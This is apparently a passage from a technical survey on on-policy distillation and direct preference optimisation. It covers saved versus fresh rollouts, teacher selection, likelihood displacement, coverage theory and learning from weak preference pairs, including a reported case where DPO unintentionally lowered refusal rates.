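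Both methods in the Qwen comparison train on the student's own responses, so the difference in compute has more to do with the feedback. Reinforcement learning typically gives one reward per response, while a teacher scores each token. Thinking Machines tested this by training a model with reinforcement learning and then using the trained model to teach the original one. Reinforcement learning took 70 updates to reach its final performance, and the student, which only had to copy the strategy already found, matched it in fewer than 10.

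### Saved student rollouts

In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on the student's own prefixes works better when those prefixes are fresh. They used 17 teacher–student pairs, with models from 1.5 to 235 billion parameters. In one set of runs, the initial student answered every training problem once, the teacher scored the answers once, and the student trained on this fixed set. The comparison runs used the same problems in the same order, but the current student wrote a new answer each time. Training on the saved answers worked better in 14 of the 17 pairs.

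They call the method "semi-on-policy", although it is on-policy only for the first update.

In one pair, Qwen3-4B-Instruct taught Qwen3-1.7B, with the student's long reasoning mode turned off. The student initially averaged 9.0% over four recent mathematics contests, and the teacher averaged 47.5%. Training on saved rollouts raised the student's average to 39.8%, compared with 26.2% for fresh ones. But the saved rollouts had a limit of 4,096 tokens and the fresh ones about 16,000, and the 26.2% comes from another group's paper. When Zhao, Fu and colleagues gave both methods the shorter limit, saved rollouts still had a final lead of 9.5 points, compared with 13.6 under the different limits.

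The choice of limit affects the reported saving in computation more. Training this pair took 5.0 GPU hours on saved rollouts, compared with 56.8 on fresh rollouts with the longer limit and 11.7 with the shorter one. For a 14-billion-parameter student with equal limits, training took 63 hours on saved rollouts and 480 on fresh ones.

Using saved rollouts also changes the loss slightly. The score $A_t$ gives the gradient of the reverse KL only if the current student generated the tokens. On saved tokens, the same update reduces the squared difference between the two models' log-probabilities. Saved rollouts still did better when Zhao, Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a reverse KL computed over several candidate tokens at each prefix, so the change in loss alone does not explain the result.

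Ai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers*, found a smaller difference. They distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-4B-Base and compared an existing method that uses saved rollouts with ordinary on-policy distillation. The saved-rollout method scored 66.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 65.4% for on-policy distillation, and each method scored higher on one of two versions of a programming test. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the saved-rollout method did better in mathematics and worse in programming. Overall, the two methods performed about equally, which makes saved rollouts useful for developers who want to avoid running the teacher throughout training.

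### Token overlap

Zhao, Fu and colleagues found that saved rollouts helped most when the two models had different ideas about the next token. At each prefix in the initial student's rollouts, they listed the 64 tokens that each model considered most likely and measured what share appeared on both lists:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|S\cap T|}{64}$$

where $S$ and $T$ are the student's and teacher's lists. If 40 tokens appear on both, the overlap is 62.5%, which was the average for the Qwen pair above. The measure ignores the order of the tokens, so two models could have a high overlap and still disagree about the best next word.

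Across the 17 pairs, the correlation between overlap and the average advantage of saved rollouts over the whole of training was −0.73. The advantage disappeared at high overlap. Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade-2 had an overlap of 89.3% with its teacher, and both methods brought the student to a score of 74.1%, just below the teacher's 74.4%. For a DeepSeek student with an overlap of 86.8%, fresh rollouts finished 2.6 points ahead. Switching that student from saved to fresh rollouts closed most of the gap.

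The correlation may partly reflect which models they tested. All 11 pairs with Qwen3 students had overlaps between 57% and 70%, and saved rollouts did better in every one. The other six, with DeepSeek and Nvidia students, had overlaps from about 70% to 89%, and the average difference was at most 1.4 points in either direction. Among the nine pairs with overlaps below 64%, overlap hardly predicts the size of the gain, which ranges from 1.5 to 7.6 points. A developer could reasonably use overlap as a warning sign, but I don't expect a precise threshold to carry over to other models.

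### How fresh rollouts go wrong

Students trained on fresh rollouts tended to write longer responses as training went on. Near the end of training, the fresh rollouts were 7% to 113% longer than the saved ones in 15 of the 16 pairs for which Zhao, Fu and colleagues tracked length. The fresh rollouts also contained more words like "wait" and "actually". When asked for the hundreds digit of a sum, for example, the initial student answered correctly in 5,688 tokens. After 201 updates on fresh rollouts, the student reached the right digit, then generated text questioning it, and hit the limit of 16,384 tokens without giving an answer.

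Zhao, Fu and colleagues suggest that such text is on-policy for the student but increasingly off-policy for the teacher, which would never have generated it. The teacher's feedback on these prefixes can be unhelpful or even harmful. Raising the length limit for fresh rollouts hurt a teacher-student pair with low overlap and helped one with high overlap, which fits this explanation.

Cutting rollouts short only partly solves the problem. When the trainers kept only the first quarter of each saved rollout and used more rollouts to make up the difference, the student learned more slowly and ended up less accurate, because it also needed feedback on the later stages of a solution.

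Zhao, Fu and colleagues replaced the saved student rollouts with teacher-written ones and kept every other setting the same, including the loss, the teacher and the offline setup. The students did worse in both pairs tested. This is good evidence that it matters which model writes the prefixes. If only the text's familiarity to the teacher mattered, the teacher's own responses should have worked best. The best prefixes in these pairs came from the student as it was before training, which is neither the on-policy choice nor the usual off-policy one.

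However, the initial student has to be reasonably capable. When the student had only been pretrained, the saved rollouts were too poor, and fresh ones worked better.

### Why a stronger teacher can be a worse one

Distillation trains a student to agree with its teacher, and the loss doesn't include the teacher's test score. Li, Zuo and colleagues demonstrated this with JustRL-1.5B, a student that had improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning. When they used its earlier version as the teacher, the student lost almost exactly what it had gained. They then tried a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family as the earlier version. This teacher scored slightly higher than the student, but the student fell to the same level as in the first experiment. On the student's text, the larger teacher apparently gave high probability to much the same tokens as the smaller one, so distillation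 didn't transfer its extra ability.

A teacher model can improve a student more if the teacher has learned something new. Li, Zuo and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek student with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as its teacher, and then with a version of that model given further reinforcement learning. The second teacher produced larger gains and closed more of the gap between student and teacher. The same happened with Qwen models.

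Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, looked for the reason in the gradients. Each prefix produces a gradient $g$, a direction in which the teacher's feedback would move the student's weights. They measured how well these directions agree:

$$C=\frac{\|\mathbb{E}[g]\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|g\|^2\big]}$$

This coherence is 1 if all the gradients are identical, 0.5 for two gradients of equal size at right angles, and 0 if the gradients cancel completely. For a 7-billion-parameter student, feedback from a teacher trained with reinforcement learning was about three times as coherent as feedback from a larger teacher with higher scores. The student learned little from the larger teacher. The reinforcement-trained teacher's strongest corrections more often came at the start of sentences and concerned how to manage the reasoning, such as when to check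 a step, while the larger teacher's more often concerned technical details. With a 1.5-billion-parameter student, coherence initially differed less between the teachers, so cancellation isn't the whole explanation.

A student can also adopt a teacher's habits without the skill that makes them useful. Hong and colleagues used JustRL-1.5B to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had not learned to reason at length. At a fixed set of points where the student could answer or keep reasoning, its probability of answering fell from 74% to 7% in 100 updates, below the teacher's 30%. But when the student kept reasoning, it reached the right answer 8% of the time, compared with 60% for the teacher from the same points. The training loss rose over the first 20 updates and then fell as the student learned to match the teacher's uncertain predictions on incoherent text, but the student's accuracy on a mathematics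 test still dropped substantially. A DeepSeek student of the same size, which already wrote long reasoning, improved with the same teacher.

Hong and colleagues found that weak students benefited from on-policy distillation after enough training on the teacher's text. Li, Zuo and colleagues also rescued failing runs this way. But Zhao, Fu and colleagues found that training first on teacher-written text lowered the final accuracy of two Qwen3 students. These students had already been through post-training and could write usable solutions, so they may have had less to gain from the teacher's text and more to lose.

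The teacher's size also matters, but a larger teacher isn't always better. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter teacher trained with reinforcement learning guided a 1.7-billion-parameter student significantly worse than a similarly trained teacher of the student's own size. The paper attributes the difference to whether the teacher's scores separate the student's correct responses from its incorrect ones. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a 0.6-billion-parameter student got the most useful signal from a copy of itself that was given a correct solution. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student answering yes-or-no questions, the best teacher was Qwen3-8B.

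A teacher that fails a problem may still give useful feedback on parts of the student's attempt. Ai and colleagues kept the student's rollouts on such problems but weighted them according to whether training on the problems the teacher could solve had also made those rollouts more likely. This raised the 4-billion-parameter student's AIME 2024 score from 66.4% to 69.1%.

### Combining several teachers

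Developers increasingly train one student from several specialists, who may disagree. Di and colleagues worked out what the student should converge to. Suppose teacher $i$ gives response $y$ a probability of $p_i(y)$ and has weight $w_i$, where the weights add up to 1 and reflect how often each teacher covers this kind of prompt. Minimising the average forward KL gives a weighted average of the probabilities, and minimising the average reverse KL gives a weighted product:

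$$\pi_F(y)=\sum_i w_i\,p_i(y)\qquad\qquad \pi_R(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Reverse KL gives a product because it averages the teachers' log-probabilities, and adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the probabilities. The direction of the KL determines whether the result is an average or a product, although Di and colleagues associate the average with off-policy distillation and the product with on-policy distillation.

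Suppose a question has one correct answer and one wrong answer. An expert teacher with a weight of 0.9 gives the correct answer a probability of 99%, and a misleading teacher with a weight of 0.1 gives it 1%. The weighted average gives the correct answer 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 89.2%. The weighted product gives the correct answer 0.99^0.9 × 0.01^0.1 = 0.625 and the wrong one 0.01^0.9 × 0.99^0.1 = 0.016. Dividing each by their sum gives the correct answer a probability of 97.5%, which is higher than the average gives it.

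The result changes if the misleading teacher is extremely confident:

| Misleading teacher's probability for the correct answer | Average (forward KL) | Product (reverse KL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 89.2% | 97.5% |
| 1 in a million | 89.1% | 94.0% |
| 1 in a billion | 89.1% | 88.7% |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | 89.1% | 38.5% |

The average can never fall below the expert's contribution of 89.1%, but the product can fall to almost zero because a single teacher can veto an answer by giving it a small enough probability. In this example, the product is worse than the average only when that probability is below about 1.5 in a billion. A model would rarely assign such an extreme probability to one token, but small differences multiply over a long response. If the misleading teacher makes the wrong answer's token ten times as likely as the right one's at 20 successive steps, the wrong answer becomes 10²⁰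 times as likely overall. Di and colleagues suggest that such vetoes may explain some failures of on-policy distillation, and note that limiting extreme scores has made training more stable.

A trainer can choose one teacher for each token, for example the most confident, instead of combining them all. *Compatibility Matters* (2026) points out that the most confident teacher may be wrong. In some of its experiments, choosing by confidence improved the student's average attempt but reduced the share of problems it solved at least once in several attempts.

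Even when no teacher is misleading, the product can do worse on longer responses. In another example by Di and colleagues, an expert with a weight of 0.9 chooses the correct first token 99% of the time, and a second teacher picks at random between two tokens at every step. The expert nearly always continues in the same way after the correct first token, but spreads its probability over every possible continuation after the wrong one. Raising probabilities to the power of 0.9 increases the total weight of these many unlikely continuations relative to the single likely one. The student's probability of starting correctly therefore falls from 98.4% for a response of one token to 84.5% for 40 tokens, and is less than half from 68 tokens on. Scoring each token on its own, as Thinking Machines do, avoids this effect because the continuations then don't affect the first token.

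## Learning from preference pairs written by other models

A preference pair gives a model a response to copy, as a teacher's answer does, and also a rejected response to avoid. In large public datasets such as UltraFeedback, other models wrote both responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, can train a model to write better responses than either one in the pair, but it can also make the chosen response less likely.

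### From reward maximisation to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference model. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the model as it was before preference training. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write the goal as

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

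where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the price of each unit of KL. Four steps turn this goal into a loss that needs neither a reward model nor fresh samples:

1. Find the best policy. Writing out the KL turns the objective into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$ plus a constant, where $\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$ and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, for which this KL is zero.
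2. Solve for the reward, which gives $r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$.
3. Assume the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. It gives the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ as $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The term $\beta\ln Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels.
4. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, and minimise the negative log-probability of the judge's choices:

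$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose the reference model writes two answers equally often, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With $\beta=1$, the best policy writes the better answer 73% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, it does so 99.995% of the time.

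The Bradley–Terry model gives every response a single reward, so it can't represent circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The derivation also describes the optimum, not the path training takes towards it.

### How both responses can become less likely

Let $\hat r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, which is the reward that the model's current probabilities imply. The gradient of the loss is

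$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w)\big)\big[\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

A training step therefore pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ is 0.5 at the start, when the model matches the reference. It rises towards 1 on pairs the model ranks wrongly and falls towards 0 on pairs it ranks correctly by a wide margin.

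The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. At the start both are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. Suppose training then lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and that of the rejected response by 12. With $\beta=0.1$, the scaled difference is 0.1 × (−2 + 12) = 1, and the loss is −ln σ(1) = 0.313. The loss has more than halved, although the chosen response is now 7.4 times less likely and the rejected one about 163,000 times less likely. If each had a probability of 10% at the start, the total probability of all other responses would have risen from 80% to 98.6%.

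*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It does no harm if the lost probability goes to equally good responses, such as rewordings of the chosen one. But Razin and colleagues found that it could also go to words with the opposite meaning. They trained models on single prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-word answers. In OLMo-1B, training to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 85% to 1% at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, while "Yes" became more likely. In Llama-3-8B, training to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" cut the probability of "Sure" from 98% to 39%, and "No" and "Never" were among the words that became more likely.

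This couldn't happen if each token's score changed independently. With one-word answers, a DPO step would then raise the chosen word's score, lower the rejected word's and leave the others unchanged, so the chosen word could only become more likely. But in a real model, each score is the inner product of the token's vector and a hidden vector that represents the text so far, so changing the hidden vector changes every token's score.

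A toy model with a single dimension, "negativity", shows the effect. Let the token values be 2 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". To make the model favor "No" over "Never" more strongly, training has to lower the hidden value, because "Never" is the more negative of the two. If the hidden value falls by 1 and the token values stay fixed, the score falls by 1 for "No" and by 2 for "Never", but rises by 1 for "Yes". If the probabilities start at 85% for "No", 10% for "Never" and 5% for "Yes", they become 68%, 3% and 29%. The model now favors "No" over "Never" more strongly, but it is also much more likely to output "Yes".

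### When training on refusals reduces them

The same effect can weaken safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to train two chat models to refuse more of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two responses to every request. If one response refused and the other complied, a judge marked the refusal as preferred. If both refused or both complied, a reward model picked the better one. The models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs.

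After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training requests, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both rates fell by similar amounts on requests the models hadn't trained on. The training didn't reward helpfulness, so the drop wasn't a trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

DPO caused the drop when the pairs used the model's own text but not when they came from a range of other models, which is the reverse of what the arguments for on-policy training might suggest. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the responses, though, because human raters had labelled the other models' responses and those pairs probably also contrasted more clearly.

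Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

Here $H_w$ is the sum of the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of the chosen response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one. The score is high when the two sums point in similar directions and $H_l$ is large, as it tends to be when the rejected response is longer. When models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, the chosen responses fell further in probability in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the fall.

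Training on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals and raised the refusal rate. Adding an SFT term for the chosen responses also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. Filtering wastes 95% of the dataset, though, and keeping more than about 15% made refusals drop again. A developer could instead construct each pair from one refusal and one harmful answer.

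### One pair or many

Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, training on many examples or long responses, and the supervised stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues showed that none of these is necessary. Displacement occurred in training on a single prompt with one-word answers, even in base models that had not been through the supervised stage.

In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took one gradient step on a single preference pair. The chosen response became more likely, as did a response similar in meaning, while the rejected response became less likely. When they took one step on a whole dataset, many chosen responses became less likely. They attribute this displacement partly to similarities between examples, because an update that lowers the probability of one rejected response can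 also lower that of a similar chosen response elsewhere in the dataset.

The two findings are compatible. In Razin and colleagues' theory, the effect of a single pair depends on how similar its responses are, and they found the most harmful shifts with near-synonyms. They also show how other examples can add to the displacement. Both accounts attribute displacement to shared parameters, either between the two responses in a pair or between different pairs. How much each contributes in an ordinary dataset is still unknown, and a test on one pair can't settle it.

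### What fixed pairs leave undetermined

DPO doesn't prevent displacement because its loss depends only on the probabilities of responses in the dataset. Suppose the reference model assigns 25% probability to response A, 25% to response B and 50% to all others, and the dataset compares only A with B. A model that assigns 40% to A, 10% to B and 50% to the others has the same loss as one that assigns 4% to A, 1% to B and 95% to the others, because A is four times as likely as B in both. Kim, Bai and colleagues prove more generally that an optimal policy can distribute probability outside the dataset in any way.

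The original objective does distinguish between these models, because its KL penalty applies to everything the model might write. The penalty is 0.10β for the first model and 0.50β for the second. An actual network also generalises from the pairs it has seen, rather than giving other responses arbitrary probabilities. This sometimes works well, but it sometimes changes the model's answer from "No" to "Yes".

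Theorists describe this as a coverage problem. A data source covers a policy well if it often produces the responses that the policy would write. If a policy writes a response 10% of the time and the data source writes it 0.1% of the time, the ratio of the two probabilities is 100, and the response may appear only after many comparisons. Raheja and Pochhi credit Song and colleagues with a proof that methods such as DPO need the data to cover every policy (global coverage), whereas online reinforcement learning needs it to cover only the best one (partial coverage).

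Taken literally, global coverage is impossible for language, because the condition must hold even for a policy that always writes the rarest response. If the maximum ratio is 1,000, every possible response must make up at least 0.1% of the data, so there can be at most 1,000 possible responses. The theorem describes the worst case, and offline DPO often works without meeting its condition. But the theorem does explain why a low loss on the pairs does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

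Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, go further and compare how quickly the two kinds of learning improve. Their main assumptions are these:

- A single reward function determines the judge's preferences, following the Bradley–Terry model.
- A policy is the starting model with its probabilities reweighted according to fixed features of each response, so training can't change the features themselves.
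- The best policy is one of these reweightings.
- The judge labels each on-policy batch of pairs according to the true preference probabilities.

They also need the best policy's responses to vary in every feature, and coverage to change fairly smoothly as a policy approaches the best one.

Let $C$ be the coverage ratio of the worst policy within a certain distance of the best one. In the worst case, a learner that has only pairs from the starting model needs a number of comparisons proportional to $C/\varepsilon^2$ to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. On-policy DPO needs a number proportional to $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. If $C$ is a million, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the constants are equal, the first learner needs 100 million comparisons and on-policy DPO needs 2.3 million.

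On-policy learning is faster because the data improves along with the model. After a sufficiently large first batch, the model is closer to the best policy, so it writes more informative pairs for the next batch. The size of that first batch must still be proportional to $C$, so on-policy training is also slow if the starting model almost never writes anything good. The logarithmic rate can apply only while coverage is the main obstacle, because noisy labels limit any learner. Even with ideal coverage, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons.

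The slow rate applies differently depending on the source of the outside text. If another model wrote the pairs, Kim, Yun and colleagues replace $C$ with that model's coverage, which may be better or worse than the starting model's. They also construct a mixed source of responses, partly designed before training, that reaches the target in two rounds without depending on $C$. In this theory, pairs are therefore more useful when they cover good responses, whether or not the current model wrote them.

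### An early comparison of online and offline training

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) had already tested the coverage explanation on small models in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. Offline runs trained directly on human preference pairs, while online runs used the same pairs to train a preference model, which then evaluated fresh responses from the current policy. Both used IPO, a relative of DPO that uses a squared loss to push the difference in log-ratios towards a fixed target. The policies had 770 million parameters, and an 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for human judgement.

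At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally gave better results on all four tasks, and its peak performance was higher on each. To test whether better coverage explained this, Tang and colleagues trained offline on a shuffled copy of every pair from an online run. Training on those pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run exactly. Training on the shuffled pairs was hardly better than training on the original offline data, except on chat, where it closed much of the gap with online training. Shuffling the pairs only slightly did not hurt performance.

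The coverage theory alone doesn't predict this, because a learner that made full use of the pairs would get the same information from them in any order. Pairs apparently also help more when they resemble what the model would write at the time it trains on them. Tang and colleagues then used the final online policies, which performed very well, to write new pairs for offline training. Models trained on these pairs improved only slightly on their starting point, while pairs close to the starting model's own writing worked better. The models are small by today's standards, but the experiment is still useful because it separates the effect of a dataset's content from the effect of its timing.

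### Own pairs and outside pairs

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice...?*, found that whether on-policy data works best depends on the model. They used two sets of preference pairs. The first came from UltraFeedback and was written by other models. For the second, the current version of the model being trained wrote two responses to each of the same prompts. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both sets. They then trained three models for two rounds with every combination of outside and own pairs. The table shows win percentages on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test in which a judge compares each answer with one by GPT-4. The percentages are adjusted for the judge's preference for longer answers.

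| Pairs in round 1 | Pairs in round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Outside | None | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | None | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Outside | Outside | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Outside | Own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own | Outside | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own | Own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama-3, which had already been through preference training, always learned more from its own pairs than from outside pairs. Zephyr, which had only been through supervised fine-tuning, learned more from outside pairs at first. After one round on outside pairs, it gained 12.5 points from its own pairs but only 3.0 from more outside pairs. Phi-2, the smallest and weakest of the three, always did at least slightly better with outside pairs.

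Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the first, "preference injection", the model rarely writes good responses, so it needs varied examples of good and bad ones. In the second, "preference fine-tuning", it has already roughly learned the judge's preferences and benefits more from high-quality responses.

To test this account, the researchers trained Zephyr on preference pairs written by Llama-3, so its gain in judge ratings could not come from having written the text itself. Llama-3's responses were better than those in UltraFeedback but less varied. At the start, Zephyr scored 13.5 with the Llama-3 pairs, about the same as the 13.7 with its own pairs and far below the 20.8 with UltraFeedback. After a round of training on UltraFeedback, it scored 29.3 with the Llama-3 pairs, 33.3 with its own and 23.8 with more UltraFeedback.

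This is good evidence that much of the difference between a model's own pairs and outside pairs comes from properties that other models' text can share. Authorship made no visible difference in the first round. In the second, the Llama pairs accounted for all but about 4 of the 9.5 points between Zephyr's own pairs and UltraFeedback, so authorship may have mattered then. Always using the best-written responses would also have failed, because that rule would have chosen the Llama pairs at the start.

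The role of variety is less certain because Sun and colleagues measured it by the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses during training. UltraFeedback's advantage in the first round could therefore come from clearer contrasts within each pair instead of a wider range of examples. Length may also have contributed. Zephyr's answers more than doubled in average length after training on outside pairs and grew by about half after training on its own pairs, and the length adjustment may not remove the whole effect.

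Sun and colleagues propose a test that identifies a model's stage before training, because the stages would explain little if they could only be inferred from which data worked better. The judge compares the model's responses with the outside ones on 2,000 prompts. If it prefers the model's responses more than half the time, the test recommends training on the model's own pairs. The test took about 3.2% as much computation as one pass through the training data.

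The test predicted the better source in eight of the nine cases in the table. The exception was Zephyr after a round on its own pairs, where the judge preferred Zephyr's responses 58% of the time but outside pairs helped more. The test was also right in all six cases with two other models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. But it can't predict whether training will be stable. With a different loss, SLiC-HF, the test pointed to Llama-3's own pairs after a round on outside pairs, and training on them lowered the model's score from 28.9 to 12.7.

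A developer can mix sources in one dataset. Pan and colleagues added the model's own responses, as rejected ones, to 10% of an outside dataset. The AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain.

If the current model writes all the rejected responses while the chosen ones stay fixed, DPO becomes similar to SFT on the chosen responses. When $\beta$ is small, the factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ in the gradient stays near 0.5 for every pair. The average of $\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta$ over the model's own responses is zero, so the updates from the rejected responses roughly cancel, leaving only the updates that make the chosen responses more likely. When Pan and colleagues tested this, DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval and SFT scored 35.8.

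### Learning from two weak responses

SFT on answers worse than a model's own usually makes the model worse. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a preference pair of such answers can still improve the model, as long as the chosen response is better than the rejected one in some useful way.

In their simplest test, Geng and colleagues counted the bold section headings in a model's responses. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 per response before training. They prepared responses to the same prompts with different numbers of headings and trained the model on them in several ways.

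| Training | Headings in the response to imitate or prefer | Headings in the rejected response | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on responses with three headings lowered the number of headings the model wrote, as expected. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, although both responses had fewer headings than the model already wrote. Reversing the pairs lowered the number, and pairs with equal numbers of headings hardly changed it, so the increase came from the difference between the responses and not from DPO in general.

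Geng and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary training. They removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model about as good as or better than Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then trained that model on the rest. Its average over eight tests fell from 57.8 to 54.0 with SFT on the chosen responses and rose to 59.0 with DPO on the pairs. An 8-billion-parameter Llama also improved slightly, from 63.9 to 64.3, when trained to prefer its own answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter model. Reversing those pairs lowered its average to 63.2.

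They then tried to match the results of training on Tülu 3's preference data without using its large models or GPT-4o as a judge. They kept Tülu 3's prompts and its 8-billion-parameter starting model, but took every chosen response from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and every rejected one from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The starting model averaged 57.2 over 11 tests. It reached 63.4 after training on the Qwen pairs and 63.0 after training on Tülu 3's preference data.

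The larger Qwen model averaged 57.5, about the same as the model in training. Even chosen responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, which averaged only 45.8, raised the trained model's average to 59.3 when the rejected responses came from a still smaller model. The pairs were labeled on the assumption that the larger model's answer was better. GPT-4o's labels matched that assumption 80.5% of the time, and training on them instead gave a similar average of 62.9. These results are useful for developers who don't have access to a strong teacher.

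### A direction without a destination

The heading experiment also shows the main danger of learning from differences. The model learned from the pairs that more headings were better, but it had no example of when to stop, and it made almost every word a heading. This may not matter for arithmetic, because an answer can't be more than correct. But the best level of length, confidence or politeness may lie between what the model does now and the extreme.

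Pan and colleagues' formula for the optimum of DPO helps to explain the overshooting. If the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the loss is lowest at

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$ and rejected responses from the reference model, this is $\pi_w$, so DPO would copy the chosen responses. With $\beta=0.1$, the ratio has an exponent of 10. Suppose the number of headings follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 3 for the chosen responses and 2 for the rejected ones. Each extra heading then multiplies the ratio by $e$, and its tenth power by about 22,000. If the reference model's number of headings also follows a bell curve, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, the optimum has a mean of 46.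 This example shows how a small difference between chosen and rejected responses can lead far outside the data, but it isn't a calculation of the 81.1, because the real pairs had fixed numbers of headings.

Geng and colleagues also proved that weak pairs can help in logistic regression, a much simpler model whose accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and the correct ones. On average, training to prefer one teacher's labels to another's moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' weight vectors. If the chosen teacher is more accurate, that difference points partly towards the correct weights, even when both teachers are worse than the student. The rest of the difference can add to the student's existing errors, but with many dimensions it rarely adds enough to outweigh the improvement.

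In one example, the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student, but only slightly. If the three models' errors are unrelated, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%, then falls towards 57%, below both teachers, if training continues indefinitely. The proof shows why weak pairs can help and why training has to stop in time, but it doesn't explain a gain as large as the 6 points in the Qwen experiment.

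### How good the chosen response has to be

Geng and colleagues repeated their experiment with all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. GPT-4o rated the quality of each model's responses from 1 to 5. The trained model's average rose with the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Higher-quality chosen responses also helped, but the gains became small once those responses were about as good as the model's own.

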